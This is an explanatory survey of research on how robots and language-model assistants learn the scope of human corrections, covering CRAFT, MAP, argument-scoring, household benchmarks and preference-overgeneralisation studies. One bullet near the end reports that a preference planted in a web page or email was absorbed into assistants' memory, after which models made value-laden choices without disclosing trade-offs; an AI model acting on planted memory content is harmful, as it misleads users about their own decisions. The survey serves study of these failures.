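*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. The method treats each correction as evidence that the corrected movement is worth more than the one it replaced, and that the robot's behaviour was losing value in the moments before the person stepped in. Combining both kinds of comparison gave strong results in inferring the person's goal for the task and predicting how soon they would intervene.

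The timing of Ana's objection could also help her robot interpret it. If she speaks as the robot approaches the table, she may dislike the interruption, but if she speaks as its gripper closes on her plate, she more likely minds losing the plate.

Wang and Fitzgerald departed from the standard approach by pooling everyone's corrections into shared value functions, which worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data as for those whose were. This helps a robot that meets new people, but it isn't evidence of a norm, because a shared preference could produce the same value function as a shared norm. People might all prefer the same smooth movement, for example, without caring how the robot moves for anyone else.

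### How CRAFT learns where a correction applies

CRAFT, the system that Zhang and colleagues built to study a correction's reach, keeps more of the detail. It treats each task as a separate job and learns from a yes or no about what the robot did:

1. The robot looks at the scene and lists the actions open to it, such as the places where it could put a glass.
2. It estimates in three ways how likely each action is to be acceptable. A memory finds the three most similar past cases and lets them vote. A rule learner keeps a probability for each of about 1,800 possible rules, for example that the right target is the one farthest from some object. An open learner fits a simple statistical model to the facts of the scene, in case none of the listed rules is right.
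3. If someone has already judged the same action in a nearly identical scene, the memory alone decides. Otherwise the robot averages the three estimates, with more weight on whichever has predicted past verdicts best.
4. It takes the most promising action if the estimate is at least 50%, and otherwise holds off. In versions that allow questions, it asks when the estimate is between 25% and 75%, up to three times per site.
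5. It updates all three predictors with the verdict. If it fails physically, for instance by not moving the object far enough, it gets no verdict and learns nothing about the rule.

The weights start at 0.6 for the rule learner and 0.2 for each of the other predictors. The system then multiplies each predictor's starting weight by the probabilities that predictor gave to all the verdicts so far. Suppose the person rejects three actions in a row, and each time the memory had given rejection a probability of 0.8 and the rule learner only 0.4. The memory's weight doubles relative to the rule learner's with each rejection, so it rises from 1/3 of the rule learner's weight to 8/3 of it.

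Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 150 simulated sites, each with a hidden rule. An acceptable action earned 1 point, an unacceptable one lost 1, and a question lost half a point. The table gives average points per job when the rule stayed fixed.

| Learner | Every scene new | Scenes often repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | 0.490 | 0.597 |
| CRAFT's combination | 0.564 | 0.650 |
| Memory alone, with questions | 0.532 | 0.651 |
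| CRAFT's combination, with questions | 0.583 | 0.681 |
| A learner that knows the rule | 0.864 | 0.853 |

The combination helps, but it still performs far worse than a robot could if someone told it the rule. It also adapts poorly when a rule changes without warning. In repeated scenes, it kept using memories from before the change and did slightly worse than memory alone (0.298 against 0.317).

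A more realistic robot simulation compared CRAFT with an agent that ran on a frontier language model and kept its own notes. CRAFT completed 96 of 120 jobs acceptably, and the agent completed 94. CRAFT asked fewer optional questions (6 versus 11) but attempted more wrong actions (13 versus 9). A computer generated all the rules and verdicts in these tests, so the tests don't show how well the method handles people who are vague or inconsistent.

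CRAFT separates failed movements from unacceptable actions, a distinction that would help a robot at a dinner table. If the robot drops Ana's fork and she says "Careful!", it should improve its grip without changing its beliefs about table manners.

CRAFT learns which situations a correction applies to. Each site has one hidden rule, and the system doesn't record who gave a verdict. If designers added a fact about whose plate the robot is reaching for, the robot might learn whether a "no" covers Ana's plate or everyone's, but it still couldn't tell Ana's private conviction from a household norm. CRAFT can't represent disagreement between people, so if Ana rejected early clearing on Monday and Ben welcomed it on Tuesday, it could treat the difference only as an error, a change of rule or the effect of some detail of the scene.

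### Systems that serve several people

Systems for shared homes and workplaces record who wants what. In *MAP* (Lee, Choi and Mutlu, 2025), users write their preferences and schedules in documents, and a group of language-model agents turns these into a plan. One agent searches the documents, another checks that the search found everything about each user, and a planner drafts the schedule, settles conflicts and explains its choices.

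The tests covered three scenarios, each with three users, 60 rules and 12 conflicts. A single GPT-4 chat agent often found only about half of the rules, and in the worst case it resolved about 30% of the conflicts. MAP did much better. Most of the 12 people who tried it were glad to let it spot conflicts, although one complained that it sometimes favored her preferences over her roommate's and sometimes did the reverse.

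MAP files everything it retrieves under a named user. Its designers wrote the rules that apply to everyone into the planner's instructions. In the shared-house instructions, the roommates have agreed on 70 degrees as the normal temperature. In the care-home instructions, the robot should settle conflicts in alphabetical order of the residents' names, so Ana would win every dispute with Ben. If all three roommates separately wrote that the house should be quiet after ten, MAP would have three matching preferences but nothing to mark them as a rule that a new roommate should follow.

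Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, take users' reasons into account. Their robot builds a network of arguments in which each one can support or attack another. Every argument starts with a base score *b* between 0 and 1. The robot adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers to get a total *E*, and then computes the argument's own strength:

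- b + (1 − b) × E² / (1 + E²) if *E* is positive
- b − b × E² / (1 + E²) if *E* is zero or negative

The robot then picks the option with the greatest strength. In an example with invented scores, "clear Ben's plate" and "wait" both start at 0.5. Ben says he wants room for a card game, which supports clearing with a score of 0.6. Ana says the guest will feel hurried, which supports waiting with a score of 0.8. Waiting reaches 0.70 and clearing 0.63, so the robot waits. If the guest then starts shuffling the cards, the robot can add that observation as an attack on Ana's argument. An attack with a score of 0.7 cuts the strength of her argument from 0.8 to 0.54. Waiting drops to 0.61, below clearing at 0.63, so the robot clears the plate.

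This is a good way to handle reasons because an objection loses force when its reason stops applying. In the researchers' example, a caregiver and an older person disagree about whether to repeat a physical test, and the robot can bring in signs that the person might fall. If there is a tie, the robot can ask the users for more arguments.

But Civit and colleagues represent agreement only as a lack of conflict between preferences. If Ana and Ben both prefer to wait, the robot waits, whether they are following a shared rule or both just like to linger. This difference matters when the guest wants an empty table, because a shared rule, unlike a shared taste for lingering, is a reason to leave the guest's plate where it is.

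Assistants that work for many users face a similar choice about storage. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes ShareMem, which lets agents share what they learn about how to do a task but keeps each preference with its user. The rule about plates fits neither category. It would never reach Ben if the system stored it as Ana's preference, and it might spread to households that have no such rule if the system stored it as a procedure for clearing tables. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) warns that pooling memories can help agents complete tasks but can also make them lose track of how each user wants the work done. It also notes that a shared store can keep a lesson specific to one person by naming that person in the entry, which is closer to what Ana's robot needs.

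### House rules that someone has already written down

*LUDIUS*, the household-robot benchmark by Kim and colleagues, distinguishes house rules from personal preferences, which these systems do not. One set of 100 episodes follows a family through Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year, and tests whether the robot respects the family's customs. Six current frontier models passed 77% to 87% of these episodes. They passed 62% to 77% of another 100 episodes, which involve several people with different knowledge or competing wishes.

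The models had more trouble with reasoning about what someone knows or believes than with rules. The six that did so well at remembering individuals' preferences passed an average of only 66% of the episodes that required it. A robot would need this kind of reasoning to judge whether Ana is right about Ben.

*LUDIUS* gives the robot the week's house rules and a history in which it has always behaved correctly, so the benchmark does not measure whether a robot can discover a rule. It also tells the robot who is speaking, which a real robot would have to work out. Some episodes include corrections, and the models pass about 88% of these. To pass, the robot has to stop or change what it is doing, but the benchmark does not check how it then acts with the next person.

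Even a written rule may not change what a robot does if the rule is too abstract. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) showed ten models pictures of household dilemmas and asked them to choose the robot's next action. When told to prioritize a value, such as privacy, that conflicted with their usual choice, the models picked the wrong action about 80% of the time. They had trouble both matching actions to values and departing from their defaults. In *LUDIUS*, by contrast, reversing the rules left nearly all the passes intact. The tests differ in many ways, but they suggest storing Ana's correction as "leave the plates until everyone has finished" rather than "be considerate at meals".

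### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

Language-model assistants often apply corrections too widely. An early paper on the problem, *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024), gives the example of a user who tells an assistant not to use emojis in emails to the user's boss. The paper found that simply putting such feedback in the model's instructions also changed answers to which the feedback didn't apply.

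To prevent this, they had GPT-4 write requests to which the feedback applied and similar ones to which it didn't, and they added unrelated requests. They trained the model to change its answers to the requests the feedback covered and keep its old answers to the rest. This reduced overgeneralisation by 30% compared with putting the feedback in the instructions. For the plate rule, a useful example of a similar case outside the rule might be Ana eating alone with an empty plate in front of her.

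Assistants with long-term memory still apply personal preferences where they don't belong. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the profiles of users with preferences such as a humorous tone or a nickname, then asked for messages to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers. The models applied between 38% and 86% of the preferences they should have left out. One opened a loan application with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" The model with the lowest rate, a small one, also left out half of the preferences it should have applied.

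Telling the models to use only suitable preferences cut the rate from 86% to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 41% to 22% for GPT-5.2. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models treat preferences as "globally enforceable rules". This is the same mistake as imposing Ana's tastes on everyone, except that here the user is the one embarrassed.

Newer models do no better on a harder test. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) contains 1,227 pairs of situations. The user's preference and request are the same in both situations, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. The situations differ in, for example, who else is present or whom a recommendation is for. Eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and answered both correctly in only 4% to 18%.

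The models could often recognise the right answer. When choosing among four written replies, seven of the eight got more than half of the pairs right. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply that recommended the urn, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop. A robot could similarly answer a question about Ben's plate correctly and still plan its evening tasks around Ana's preference.

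The figures for written answers leave out pairs in which a model offered both options, although offering both may be sensible at a dinner table. A stricter instruction also lowered the share of pairs in which GPT-6 Astra used the preference both times, from 71% to 54%. Searching the memory by topic would not help much, because an automatic relevance check classified the preference as relevant to both situations in 98.6% of pairs. Ana's rule will likewise seem relevant whenever there is a plate on the table, whether or not she is there.

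Other failures come from how assistants write and retrieve their memories:

- *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) describes an assistant that had to recall what three members of a group had said about a video. It matched their reactions to the wrong people. If the robot credits Ana's objection to Ben, it will record him as having objected and her as having said nothing.
- *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a stored preference such as "keep it brief" can make an assistant leave out information that the user needs for a decision. Assistants can even pick up such a preference from a line in a web page or an email. After researchers planted one, two models made value-laden choices for the user without mentioning the trade-off in 80% to 95% of answers, compared with none before.
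- *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) reports a case in which four memory systems had all stored a user's objection to unprompted reminders. Only one of them showed it to the assistant before it decided whether to send another.

### Which question to ask

A robot that cannot tell what a correction covers can ask, but whether a question is worth the interruption depends on the odds and the harms involved. What it asks and whom it asks also matter. With CRAFT, the robot asks whether each action open to it is acceptable, so at dinner it would have to ask about every plate. The answers would show which plates are off limits but not who thinks so. Zhang and colleagues also tried choosing questions to determine how widely a correction applies, but this did not improve results.

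For social scope, a few questions do most of the work. The table shows the answers to expect if everyone is frank.

| Question | Ana's preference | Ana's conviction | Household norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Ana: "Should I wait with Ben's plate too?" | "No, just mine." | "Yes." | "Yes." |
| To Ana: "Is that a rule here?" | "No." | "Yes", if she thinks Ben agrees | "Yes." |
| To Ben, alone: "Do you mind if I clear Ana's plate while a guest is eating?" | "No." | "No." | "Yes." |

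For an ordinary household, the robot initially assigns a probability of 30% to a preference, 20% to a conviction and 50% to a norm. If Ana says it should wait before clearing Ben's plate too, her answer rules out a preference and raises the probability of a norm to 71%. Only Ben can settle whether it is a conviction or a norm. The robot asks him about Ana's plate because he might want to keep his own for personal reasons.

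The robot should choose its question based on the decision it has to make. If Ana is at the table and Ben has just finished, the robot mainly needs to know whether she minds about his plate, so it should ask her. If she is out for the evening, her answer matters less than Ben's.

Questions can also have side effects. In *Language-Capable Robots May Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms*, Ryan Blake Jackson and Tom Williams (2019) studied robots that respond to an objectionable command by asking what the person meant. Such a question implies that the robot will comply once it has the details. Jackson and Williams found that it misled people about the robot's intentions and weakened their sense that the norm applied in that situation. Designers can cause this by accident if they have the robot resolve ambiguous wording before it checks whether the act is acceptable.

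A similar effect is plausible here, although table manners matter less than the norms in those experiments, and Ana's robot would be asking about a prohibition, not a command. "Shall I take Ben's plate now?" implies that early clearing is normal, and a guest who hears it may conclude that nobody in this house minds.

"Should I wait with Ben's plate too?" avoids that suggestion but makes the opposite one. Even if Ana was thinking only of her own plate, she may say "Yes, I suppose so" because waiting sounds polite. Suppose she would do this 20% of the time if she had only a preference. A "yes" would then raise the probability of a norm to 66% instead of 71%, and a preference would still have a probability of 8%. If Ben hears her and nods, the robot's question may have helped create the rule it was asking about. "Did you mean just your plate, or everyone's?" is more neutral because it offers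 both answers equally.

### A proposal for a memory entry

To use the answers, the robot has to store them with the correction. The table below is a proposal for what one entry might contain and isn't taken from an existing system. It uses the earlier example of the more casual household, in which Ben calls out at the same moment as Ana.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Act and situation | Clearing Ana's plate at dinner, with Ben and a guest still eating |
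| Speaker | Ana |
| Source | Spoken directly to the robot, with the date |
| Wording | "You don't clear plates while people are eating." |
| Reason | None given |
| Endorsers | Ben, who said "Leave it" without waiting for Ana |
| No reaction | The guest |
| Probability of being shared | 84% household norm, 10% Ana's conviction, 6% Ana's preference |

The entry belongs in the household's store, not in Ana's profile, but it still names her so that the robot doesn't mistake ten objections from her for the views of ten people. The source field lets the robot give little weight to a "rule" it picked up from a recipe website. Anything Ben says in private, such as that he has been humouring Ana, needs a restriction on who can hear it, or the robot may repeat it to her.

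The robot should keep the wording of a correction and a record of who endorsed it, even after it has calculated the probabilities. Suppose it notices over the following months that Ben backs Ana up whatever she says, and that he had seen her raise her hand before he spoke. It can reopen the entry, treat his "Leave it" as deference, and lower the probability of a household norm from 84% to 63%. If it had saved only the 84%, it could not tell how much of that figure came from Ben.

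A record of who gave and who endorsed each correction would also help when someone moves out. In Pathak and Krishna's simulation, the robot retained a departed user's habit until the researchers deleted that user's corrections. If Ana left, Ben's robot could drop her wish to keep her plate until coffee. It should keep the rule about waiting for everyone to finish if Ben still endorses it, and the entry identifies him as the person to ask.
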